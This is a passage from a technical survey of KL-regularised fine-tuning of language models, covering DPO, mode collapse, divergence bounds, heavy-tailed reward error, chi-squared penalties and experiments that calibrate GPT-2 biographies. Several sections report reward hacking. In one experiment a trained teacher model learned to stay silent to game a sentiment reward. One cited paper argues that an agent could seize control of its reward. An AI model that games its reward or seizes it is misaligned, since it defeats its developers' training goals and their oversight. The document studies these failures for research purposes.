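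The analogy fits worst when the model acts in an environment, such as by querying a search engine or negotiating with a person. Suppose a model can sell an item now for a guaranteed reward of 0.5, or hold an auction that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The old model chooses each option half of the time, and β is 0.1. Tilting whole episodes by their reward, as the Bayesian formula would, produces a distribution in which 94% of episodes are auctions, nearly all of them successful. But the model controls only whether to hold an auction, not how the bidding goes. If the penalty applies to the model's own choices, the optimum tilts by *expected* reward, and the model holds an auction about 2% of the time. The two calculations agree for a single text, because all of the randomness comes from the model.

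### Direct preference optimisation

The same optimum leads to a popular way of training on preferences without a separate reward model. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise presents it as a consequence of the KL-control solution. Solving the tilting formula for the reward, with x now the prompt and y the answer, gives

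r(x, y) = β · log [π(y|x) / π0(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

So every model is the optimum for some reward, and one can read that reward off by comparing the model with the reference. The usual statistical model of preferences says that people prefer answer y1 to answer y2 with probability σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Taking the difference cancels log Z(x), which would have been impossible to compute. What remains depends only on probabilities that the two models can supply. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

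−log σ( β · log [π(y⁺|x)/π0(y⁺|x)] − β · log [π(y⁻|x)/π0(y⁻|x)] )

DPO's derivation therefore includes a KL penalty, but its training does not compute the KL divergence. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the two answers in each pair in the dataset. If the probabilities of both answers fall tenfold, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability can go to answers outside the dataset. The tilted distribution is the optimum when the preference data cover the whole range of answers and the model can fit them, but a finite set of pairs leaves much of the distribution unconstrained.

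### Does the penalty itself cause mode collapse?

Models trained by reinforcement learning often settle on one or a few kinds of answer when many would do, which researchers call mode collapse. A common explanation is that training minimises the mode-seeking direction of the KL divergence, D(π‖p), where π is the model being trained and p is the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes this view and proposes a training method that approximates the opposite direction, D(p‖π), within each group of sampled answers.

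GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, think that this explanation misses something more basic. The mode-seeking story holds when a model is too simple to match its target. A sufficiently flexible model can match it by minimising either divergence. The trouble, in their view, is that the target itself is often narrow. Under the tilted distribution, the log-odds of any two answers are

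log [p_β(y1)/p_β(y2)] = log [π0(y1)/π0(y2)] + [r(y1) − r(y2)]/β

If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues call commonly used, the higher-reward answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the answers keep their old odds at every β, so lowering the penalty does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

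Switching the penalty to D(π0‖π) changes the formula but doesn't remove the problem. The optimum is then

p(y) = β · π0(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers with equal rewards again keep their old odds. Using this penalty is also not the same as minimising D(p‖π) towards a fixed target, which is what the advocates of "mode-covering" training have in mind.

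For example, suppose the old model gives answer A 60% of the time and answers B and C 20% of the time each. C is always wrong and gets a reward of 0.

| Rewards for A, B, C | β | A, B, C with penalty D(π‖π0) | A, B, C with penalty D(π0‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 75.0%, 25.0%, 0.0% | 73.6%, 24.5%, 1.8% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 75.0%, 25.0%, 0.0% | 74.9%, 25.0%, 0.2% |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 52.5%, 47.5%, 0.0% | 43.8%, 54.2%, 1.9% |
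| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.0%, 100.0%, 0.0% | 5.9%, 93.9%, 0.2% |

The argument holds when the rewards are unequal and β is small. A slightly worse answer almost disappears under the usual penalty and becomes rare under the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability. That is true, but A's probability in the last row is about one in 7,000, so the model would rarely produce it.

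When answers have equal rewards, whether a target counts as "collapsed" depends on the goal. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability, so a target that preserves the old model's lopsided probabilities fails their test. For a developer who wants to preserve the old model, keeping A and B at three to one is right, because it is the KL-minimal way to remove C.

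In their main language-model experiment, they asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number that was either 1 or 2 and gave both answers a reward of 1. At penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.03, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up producing a single number, in most cases 1, which the original model preferred. The optimum keeps the original odds between 1 and 2, so unless the original model almost never said 2, these runs favoured one number more strongly than the optimum does. Any run that settled on 2 also shifted towards the answer the original model preferred less. Something in the training process, beyond the target itself, must have contributed.

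### How training can overshoot its target

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, identify one such process. They analyse a simple model that has one adjustable score per answer and follows the gradient of the average reward. The log-odds of answers i and j then change at the rate

p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

where a_i is the reward of answer i minus the current average. An answer's own probability multiplies its update, so common answers gain faster than rare ones that are just as good.

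In the three-answer example with rewards 1, 1 and 0, the average reward is 1 − p_C, so A and B both have an advantage of p_C. The log-odds of A over B grow at the rate p_C · (p_A − p_B). In a numerical solution starting from 60%, 20% and 20%, A reaches 90% and B falls to 9% by the time C falls to 1%. Conditioning the old model on a correct answer would give A 75% and B 25%. Plain reward maximisation therefore removes most of B's probability even though B is correct.

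Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, even when rewards are equal. In this example the drift continues but slows as C disappears, because its speed is proportional to C's share. They also write that the rate formula holds whatever the KL regularisation, as long as the objective remains expected return, but a KL penalty changes the objective. It effectively subtracts β · log [π(y)/π0(y)] from each answer's reward, which makes B worth more than A once B has become too rare. When A is at 90% and B at 9%, this pull back towards three to one is nearly three times as strong as the drift if β is 0.1, but less than a thirtieth as strong if β is 0.001. The optimum is the same for both, but at the smaller β a training run of ordinary length may never get near it. This could explain much of what happened in the experiment with 1 and 2, though a real network shares its weights between answers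 and is more complicated than three adjustable scores.

Dymetman describes another cause, which applies when the model can't represent its target. In his example, sequences have three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The model has access only to the middle token when it chooses the last one, so it can't reliably copy the first, but it can repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do this, out of nine valid ones. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on just one. Reducing the penalty gives validity more weight relative to staying close to the old model, and this model produces valid sequences most reliably when its output is most repetitive.

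Here the direction of the divergence does matter, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* maintains. Let p* be the old model conditioned on validity. Minimising D(p*‖π) within the same limited family keeps the model much closer to p*. But it raises the share of valid outputs only from about 35% to 39%, so it preserves variety by barely improving validity. Dymetman also finds collapse at small β in a version of the example where the model could represent p* perfectly. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β substantially reduces the collapse, which again suggests that the path training takes contributes to it.

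Most proposed remedies aim for more variety than the old model had. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of rarer good answers so that the optimum gives all good answers the same probability, and many of their runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often its outcome appears in the current batch. On a test that asks for as many valid causal explanations as possible, this raised the share a model found from 16% to 44%, with a KL penalty in both cases. For the three answers, both methods aim for half A and half B. That suits a search for new molecules or hypotheses, but it discards the old model's preference for A, which KL-minimal fine-tuning is meant to keep.

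## What a small KL divergence does and does not guarantee

Training can miss its target, so a developer usually has only an approximation of the KL-minimal model and an estimate of its KL divergence from the old model. A small divergence puts a useful limit on changes to common behaviour, but a much weaker limit on changes to behaviour that the old model almost never showed.

### How far averages can move

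The basic guarantee is Pinsker's inequality. For any event A, meaning any set of texts,

|π(A) − π0(A)| ≤ √(D(π‖π0)/2)

At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, no event's probability can change by more than 10 percentage points, whether the event is a reply in French, a refusal or a mistake in arithmetic. This includes events the developer didn't think of in advance. If a feature always lies between a and b, its average can change by at most 0.1(b − a), so the average of a toxicity score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.1.

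The limit loosens quickly as the divergence grows. At 2 nats it reaches 100 percentage points, so it no longer rules anything out. A model that diverges by 0.01 nats per token reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the square-root rule to rewards without an upper bound. If the reward's tails under the old model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average reward can rise by at most σ · √(2D), which is 4σ at 8 nats.

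The Pythagorean identity gives a tighter bound when the developer has a target. Suppose a model writes half of its biographies about women, as required, and diverges from the old model by 0.75 nats. If any model that meets the target must diverge by at least 0.65 nats, this one is 0.10 nats from the KL-minimal solution. By Pinsker's inequality, every event's probability is then within 22 percentage points of its value under that solution. Applying the inequality to the full 0.75 nats would only place each probability within 61 points of its value under the old model.

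### The price of a rare behaviour

A limit of 22 points offers little reassurance about a dangerous behaviour that the old model showed one time in a million. As with the all-women biographies, making an event of probability ε certain takes a KL divergence of log(1/ε) nats. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, this is 13.8 nats, which averages 0.014 nats per token over a 1,000-token reply.

Making the behaviour merely common takes much less. The highest probability δ that a divergence D allows is the solution of

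δ · log(δ/ε) + (1 − δ) · log[(1 − δ)/(1 − ε)] = D

| D(π‖π0) in nats | Pinsker's limit on any event's change | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 points | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 22 points | 1.2% |
| 1 | 71 points | 9.5% |
| 13.8 | none | 100% |

These are worst cases, in which the whole divergence comes from changing the probability of one behaviour. The exact KL-minimal solution is far safer. In the biography example, it makes no text more than 6.76 times as likely as before, so a one-in-a-million behaviour stays below seven in a million. Another model with the same divergence of 0.65 nats could show that behaviour 6.4% of the time.

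KL divergence also does not depend on what the texts mean. Replacing "Hello" with "Hi" in 1% of replies gives the same KL divergence as replacing a safe dose with a fatal one in 1% of replies, if the probabilities involved are the same.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a large change. If one prompt in a thousand now always gets a reply that used to have a probability of one in a million, the average divergence rises by only 0.014 nats. The average also leaves out prompts outside the set it is computed on, such as those from earlier tasks, unless the developer measures the divergence on them too.

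### When the reference model is itself an imitation

A pretrained language model imitates people, and a developer may trust the people more than the model. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL penalty towards the pretrained model can fail to keep the fine-tuned model close to human behaviour.

Pretraining makes D(τ‖π0) small, where π0 is the base model and τ is the distribution of what the people it imitates would do. The KL penalty keeps D(π‖π0) small, where π is the fine-tuned model. Even together, these do not limit D(π‖τ), because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, if the people would never do a certain thing, and the base model does it one time in a million but otherwise matches them, D(τ‖π0) is a millionth of a nat, so the imitation is nearly perfect. A fine-tuned model that does it 1% of the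 time diverges from the base model by only 0.08 nats, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues prove that improving the imitation barely closes the gap, even for an ideal predictor. Their predictor assigns a weight to every computer program that might have produced the human record. The initial weight halves with each extra bit of program length, and the predictor then shifts weight towards the programs that predict the record well.

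For any program that has predicted the people well so far, there is a longer program that copies it until some unprecedented event and then does whatever earns the most reward. The two programs have made identical predictions up to now, so past data cannot favour either. If the longer one needs Δ extra bits, it still has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. When the event happens, the predictor must therefore give reward-maximising behaviour a probability of roughly 2^(−Δ) or more, so an agent can switch to that behaviour with a KL divergence from the predictor of at most about 0.69 · Δ nats. If Δ were 100 bits, the total would be at most about 69 nats for the rest of the agent's life, however long that was.

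The extra bits have to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good plan, and these descriptions may all be short. As training data grows, the simplest events stop being new, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues worry about this because they expect a capable agent to get near-maximal reward by seizing control of the reward.

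Such a predictor is impossible to compute, so no real system is one, and nobody knows what Δ would be for a neural network. The researchers therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a base language model. It wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning changed only the teacher's lines. The reward was the positivity of each student reply, which a small sentiment classifier scored from 0 to 1. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune because the agent either found a strategy whose reward far exceeded the penalty or never began to improve. The researchers instead built a hard limit on the KL divergence into the network, set at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

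With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once a conversation has gone silent, the base model also assigns high probability to more silence. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more reward, into the conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as the judge, rated the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher and 85% with the 10-nat teacher.

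Longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence had a lower divergence per token, yet the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a limit of 10 nats and rose with a limit of 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence.

They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (e^10 is about 22,000) has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher is further from the people than from the model that imitates them. But this is a guess about the training data, and web text may well contain enough broken transcripts to make blank turns more common than they suppose. The experiment was also small, with seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. They acknowledge that it doesn't test whether reward-maximising plans are simple in general. But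 it is good evidence that a one-off divergence can cause a lasting change.

Their alternative is to regularise towards a more pessimistic imitation. For each action, this reference uses the lowest probability under any hypothesis about the people that still has substantial weight. If the chance of a blank reply is 2%, 0.1% and 0 under three such hypotheses, the reference uses 0. As long as the true hypothesis is among them, an action's probability under the reference is never higher than the probability that the people take it. D(π‖reference) is then at least as large as D(π‖τ), so a limit on the first is also a limit on the second.

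These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remainder to ask a person for help. Someone therefore has to be available, although the agent asks less often over time. The rule may also exclude useful actions that no person would have thought of. The biggest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such a reference for a large language model.

A reference policy can also be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policy was learned from expert demonstrations and gave a normal distribution over movements. Away from the demonstrations, the reference's standard deviation σ0 shrank towards zero. The KL divergence includes the term (μ − μ0)²/(2σ0²), where μ and μ0 are the average movements of the new policy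 and the reference. If these differ by 1, and σ0 falls from 1 to 0.1, the term rises from 0.5 to 50 nats. The penalty then pushes the robot towards movements that the demonstrations don't support. Using references that stayed uncertain away from the demonstrations fixed the problem.

### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

The penalty can fail even with a perfectly trustworthy reference if the reward has a certain kind of error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. Their result depends on how often extreme rewards occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

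To exploit a heavy tail, pick a high threshold t and raise the share of outputs with reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs earn more than t each, so the average reward rises by roughly c or more. The divergence is about

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

With a heavy tail, log[1/P(U > t)] grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the threshold t rises. The divergence doesn't approach zero when the tail is light. The table compares rewards with tails t^(−3) and e^(−t), using c = 10 for both.

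| Tail of the reward | Threshold | New share above it | Rise in average reward | D(π‖π0) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, t^(−3) | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Heavy, t^(−3) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
| Light, e^(−t) | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 |
| Light, e^(−t) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, even the most efficient change to the model needs 7.6 nats for a gain of 10.

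If true quality is light-tailed and only the error is heavy-tailed, average quality returns to the old model's level as the divergence goes to zero. Measured reward can still be arbitrarily high, but all of the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it.

The tilting formula also breaks down here. Its constant Z is the old model's average of exp(r/β), which is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward at any value of β. The penalised objective therefore has no optimum, because for any model there is another that scores higher. This does not determine which model training will find. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow, in which case true quality might improve too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed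 value.

When the tails are light, a bounded divergence implies a bounded average reward. If the error is also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact except on outputs with quality between −1 and 1, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores mostly go to outputs in that range with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually leaves average quality no higher than 1.

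Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. Llama 7B-chat was so unlikely to produce the best one that making it do so 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

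This is reassuring about those two models on ordinary text, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error. The result also means that measured over-optimisation needs another explanation, which Kwa and colleagues suspect is errors that depend on quality.

Bounding the reward rules out the heavy-tail problem and is often harmless, but it is a poor idea when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards receives the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

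### Penalising large probability ratios

KL divergence tolerates these changes because it averages the *logarithm* of the ratio π(x)/π0(x), which grows slowly. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π0) = E_π[π(x)/π0(x)] − 1

Raising the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. In the heavy-tailed rows of the table above, chi-squared is about 100,000 at the lower threshold and 100 million at the higher one, so raising the threshold no longer helps.

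The guarantee that comes with it is short to state. The average of any feature can change by at most its standard deviation under the old model times √χ². The heavy-tailed reward in the table has a standard deviation of 0.87, so a gain of 15 needs a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, however the model achieves it. (Some heavy-tailed rewards have infinite variance, and this guarantee doesn't cover them.)

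Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the same idea to the reward model's errors, using chi-squared to limit how large they can become as the language model changes. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is e on the old model's outputs, its average absolute error on the new model's outputs is at most e · √(1 + χ²).

In a version of their example, the old model gives a dependable answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have a probability of 1 in 2,000. All remaining answers are worth 0. The preference data include neither rare answer, and the reward model happens to swap their values.

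| Penalty | β | Dependable answer | Worthless answer rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.05 | 4% | 96% |
| KL, best β for this case | 0.145 | 94% | 3% |
| Chi-squared | 0.05 | 99.6% | 0.35% |

A careful choice of β rescues KL from disaster here, but not from a loss that chi-squared mostly avoids.

Huang and colleagues turn this into a training method with a one-line change to DPO, replacing each log-ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. If rewards span a range R, the new method can increase an answer's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. They prove that the new method needs enough preference data to cover the policy it is compared against, rather than every policy it could learn.

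In a test on summarising Reddit posts, the new method won 56.5% of comparisons against a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, both at DPO's usual settings. With β ten times smaller and four passes through the data, the new method won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. The same β imposes a stronger penalty in the new method, so this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The practical benefit of the new method is that a badly chosen β does less harm.

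Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared to guarantee an improvement in the true reward. Suppose the measured and true rewards have correlation ρ on the old model's behaviour, and express both in standard deviations. The measured reward is then ρ times the true one, plus √(1 − ρ²) times an uncorrelated remainder, whose average can rise by at most √χ². It follows that

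true gain ≥ [measured gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²] / ρ

With a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a measured gain of 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.375 if the correlation ρ between the measured and true rewards is 0.8, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.07 if ρ is 0.5. The penalty should therefore be stronger for a worse proxy, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sets the penalty's weight to the measured reward's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²).

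For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the two policies visit each situation and what they do there. They tested this in simulated traffic, a simulated pandemic, blood-glucose control and RLHF. A chi-squared penalty often achieved a higher true reward than a KL penalty, and its results were usually less sensitive to the penalty's strength.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) responds most directly to the heavy-tail result. It uses the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable order in which order 1 is KL and order 2 is log(1 + χ²). It proves that, for any order above 1, a fixed divergence limits the average reward for a broad class of heavy tails. The class excludes power laws such as t^(−3), though the standard-deviation argument above covers t^(−3).

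Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on a reward made heavy-tailed by raising its size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. Under the KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the outputs rose and then collapsed. Under penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar in a further test where the model searched for token strings that fool a reward model. They say that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the first test shows what would happen with heavy tails but doesn't measure how common they are.

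For KL-minimal fine-tuning, the main drawback of chi-squared is that it preserves less of the old model's structure. In the earlier example of French replies, penalising the squared change made formality depend on language, whereas KL kept the two independent. Chi-squared can also give zero probability to low-reward outputs that the old model sometimes produced. And it heavily penalises making a rare behaviour common, whether the developer fears that behaviour or wants it. Making half of all texts contain "amusing", up from 6 in 100,000, takes about 4.2 nats of KL divergence but a chi-squared divergence of more than 4,000.

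Huang and colleagues assume bounded rewards for their guarantees, and their best choice of β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. They also prove that no method can offer the same kind of guarantee when preferences are not transitive, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### The case for keeping KL

Cohen and colleagues criticise KL regularisation, but they don't think KL is the wrong divergence. They show that a limit on total variation, the largest change in any event's probability, would do much worse. Under that limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even when the reference is perfect. A finite D(π‖π0) at least guarantees that whatever was impossible under the reference stays impossible.

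The best defence of KL regularisation is that much of the trouble comes from trusting the reward too much, which a developer can fix directly. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that KL regularisation, combined with a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the reward, makes near-optimal use of a fixed dataset that covers only the best policy. In the experiments of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty clearly helped with an ordinary reward model, but the language model did better without the penalty when the reward model was pessimistic. This supports fixing the reward first, and also suggests that the KL penalty was partly compensating for a bad reward.

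This reply is strongest when a developer only wants to set a statistic. A feature such as "this biography is about a woman" is always 0 or 1, so a classifier's error on any text is at most 1 and can't be heavy-tailed. The rare-behaviour problem remains only to the extent that training misses the KL-minimal solution.

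## Experiments that set a chosen statistic

Experiments are needed to tell whether training reaches the KL-minimal solution. In those described here, researchers chose a target in advance, such as 50% women, trained a model towards it and measured how close the model came. Most also checked what else had changed, some much more thoroughly than others.

### From the formula to a trained model

Khalifa and colleagues work in two steps. The first finds the weights λ in the tilting formula. They draw a large batch of texts x_1, ..., x_N from the old model and estimate the features' averages under the tilted distribution by weighting each text:

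μ(λ) ≈ Σ exp(λ·φ(x_j)) · φ(x_j) / Σ exp(λ·φ(x_j))

Changing λ changes only the weighting, so the same batch works for every value tried. Gradient descent adjusts λ until the estimated averages are close to the targets.

The second step trains a model π to imitate the tilted distribution p. If the developer had samples from p, this would be ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which minimises D(p‖π). Distributional policy gradients (DPG), a method that Tetiana Parshakova and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimises the same divergence with samples from some other model q. For each sampled text x, it moves the network's weights in the direction

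[P(x)/q(x)] · ∇ log π(x), where P(x) = π0(x) · exp(λ·φ(x))

The second factor is the direction that most increases the probability of x. DPG is therefore supervised fine-tuning on texts that a model wrote, with more weight on the texts that q produces less often than p would. (P is p without the constant Z, which only changes the step size.)

At first, q is the old model. In the biography example, each biography of a woman then counts 12.5 times as much as any other. Sampling from the old model works poorly for rare features, because almost none of the sampled texts have them. Khalifa and colleagues therefore replace q with the current model whenever they estimate that it is closer to p. In tests with single words, this sped up training, most for the rarest word, which GPT-2 used in about one text in 10,000.

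### Requiring every text to comply

Khalifa and colleagues used pointwise constraints on GPT-2 in their first 17 experiments. Nine required every text to contain a particular word, four required a word from a list on a topic such as politics, and four required a classifier to give each text a certain label, such as "very positive". The team compared DPG with plain reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, reinforcement learning that used P(x) as the reward, and Ziegler and colleagues' method, which adds a KL penalty.

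Plain reinforcement learning soon met the constraint almost perfectly, but its texts were repetitive and far from GPT-2's. Using P(x) as the reward favours the most probable compliant text. Under the "very positive" constraint, all 10,000 sampled outputs were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism. With the KL penalty, two sentences made up 80% of the outputs. This is far from the optimum of the penalised objective, so training must have gone wrong.

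DPG stayed closest to GPT-2 and produced the most varied texts overall. Its compliance was slightly lower on average than that of the KL-penalised runs, but it was still rising when training stopped.

### The biographies

To test distributional constraints, Khalifa and colleagues used the version of GPT-2 that writes Wikipedia-style biographies. They ran one experiment on the share of women, one on four professions together, and four that combined the 50% target for women with a requirement that every biography be about a single profession. The table shows the first two and the hardest of the last four.

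| Experiment | Feature | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four professions | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sport | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Women and science | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |
| | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |

The paper also gives the first result as 35.6%. Every share moved in the right direction, but the large increases fell well short of their targets. The odds of a biography being about a woman rose about sevenfold instead of the required 12.5-fold, and the odds of science rose about 17-fold instead of 44-fold.

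### Why the models fell short

Part of the shortfall may come from the first step, where Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting λ once the squared error was below 0.01. For a single target, that allows an error of up to 10 percentage points, so the distribution they were training towards could have had as few as 40% women.

Khalifa and colleagues looked for a deeper cause using the word "amazing". They generated a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained the word. These are exact samples from the KL-minimal solution, so errors in λ or DPG can't affect them. They then fine-tuned the model on all but 500 of these texts, using ordinary supervised training. When the model was best at predicting the remaining 500, only 56% of its outputs contained "amazing". Further training raised this share, but by then the model was memorising its training examples.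 They suggest that it is hard to impose such a constraint strictly without moving far from the original model.

That explanation is plausible for a word that can appear anywhere in a text, because the model has to keep steering towards it. It is weaker for the biographies, where the name at the start usually determines whether the subject is a woman. With only 4,100 examples, the model could also have started memorising them long before the network reached its limits.

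Later work points to noise in the training. When q is the current model, DPG weights each text by P(x)/π(x). Even if π matches p exactly, every text has the weight Z, so each batch changes the model in a random direction, and these changes cancel only on average. Korbak and colleagues subtract Z from every weight. This leaves the average update unchanged, because ∇ log π(x) averages zero over the model's own samples, and it makes every update exactly zero when π matches p. They tested the change on ten tasks. On the "amazing" task, with batches of 256 texts, the model trained with the new version used the word in half of its outputs after a million samples, while the one trained with the original version never reached that rate.

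The choice of divergence also affects the result. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) kept the same kinds of target and varied how training measures the distance to them. Its method, f-DPG, can minimise any f-divergence, which is an average of some convex function f of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. The paper compares D(p‖π), D(π‖p), total variation and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

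All four divergences are zero when π matches p, but until then they weight samples differently. Under D(p‖π), a text that p favours and the model rarely writes gets a very large weight, so one such sample can dominate a batch. D(π‖p) uses the logarithm of the ratio p/π, which makes those weights smaller, but it strongly pushes the model away from texts that are improbable under p.

In the word experiments, training with the alternative objectives reached a lower D(p‖π) than minimising D(p‖π) directly. This is good evidence that Khalifa and colleagues' models fell short partly because of noisy training, and not only because of GPT-2's limits. The alternatives also did better than minimising D(p‖π) on biographies that had to mention science, with half of them about women. Minimising D(π‖p) gave the best results there, but the text was less varied.

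Go and colleagues recommend Jensen-Shannon as a default because it balanced compliance and variety well across their experiments. But even with better divergences, the models didn't always reach the target. One experiment used a classifier that scores how favourably a text portrays a group. Texts about Muslims averaged 0.385 before training, and the target was 0.568, the average for texts about Christians. The trained models averaged about 0.455, less than two fifths of the way to the target.

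In all of this work, closeness to the old model is built into the target p, and the usual checks on preservation are D(π‖π0) and measures of text diversity. These checks can catch a model that has collapsed into repetition, but they would probably miss one that had become worse at a specific skill, such as getting dates right.

### The relax and reward losses

Smith and colleagues studied the same problem in models with up to nine billion parameters, and in image and protein generators. They call the problem calibration and propose two training methods for it.

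Their reward loss is D(π‖p), with λ estimated from the old model's samples much as before. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the usual KL-penalised objective with β = 1 and λ·φ(x) as the reward. The targets determine this reward, so the developer doesn't have to guess it.

Their relax loss needs no λ at all:

L(π) = |E_π[φ(x)] − μ|² + γ · D(π‖π0)

The first term is the squared distance from the targets, and the developer chooses γ. The optimum is again an exponential tilt of the old model, but it falls slightly short of the targets. For a single feature, setting the derivative to zero gives a shortfall of γλ/2, where λ is the weight of the tilt at the optimum. In the biography example, γ = 0.1 gives 39.5% women, γ = 0.01 gives 48.8% and γ = 0.001 gives 49.9%. A smaller γ is therefore more accurate in principle, but it also weakens the KL penalty that limits how much noisy training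 changes other behaviour. Smith and colleagues tried several values of γ in each experiment.

Both losses need only samples and their probabilities. A batch from a perfectly calibrated model will still miss the target slightly by chance, so the squared error from a batch is too large on average. Smith and colleagues subtract an estimate of this excess.

### Rare features and many targets

The first experiment tested the losses on a generator whose outputs are numbers in two clusters, a problem simple enough that the KL-minimal solution could be calculated. Both losses could raise one cluster's share from 50% to 80%.

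The goal of the next experiment was to halve the share of a rare cluster, using batches of 100 samples. When the cluster made up 1% of the outputs, both losses removed 80% to 90% of the error. At 0.1% they still removed about half, even though nine out of ten batches would at first contain no samples from the cluster. Performance was worse below 0.1%.

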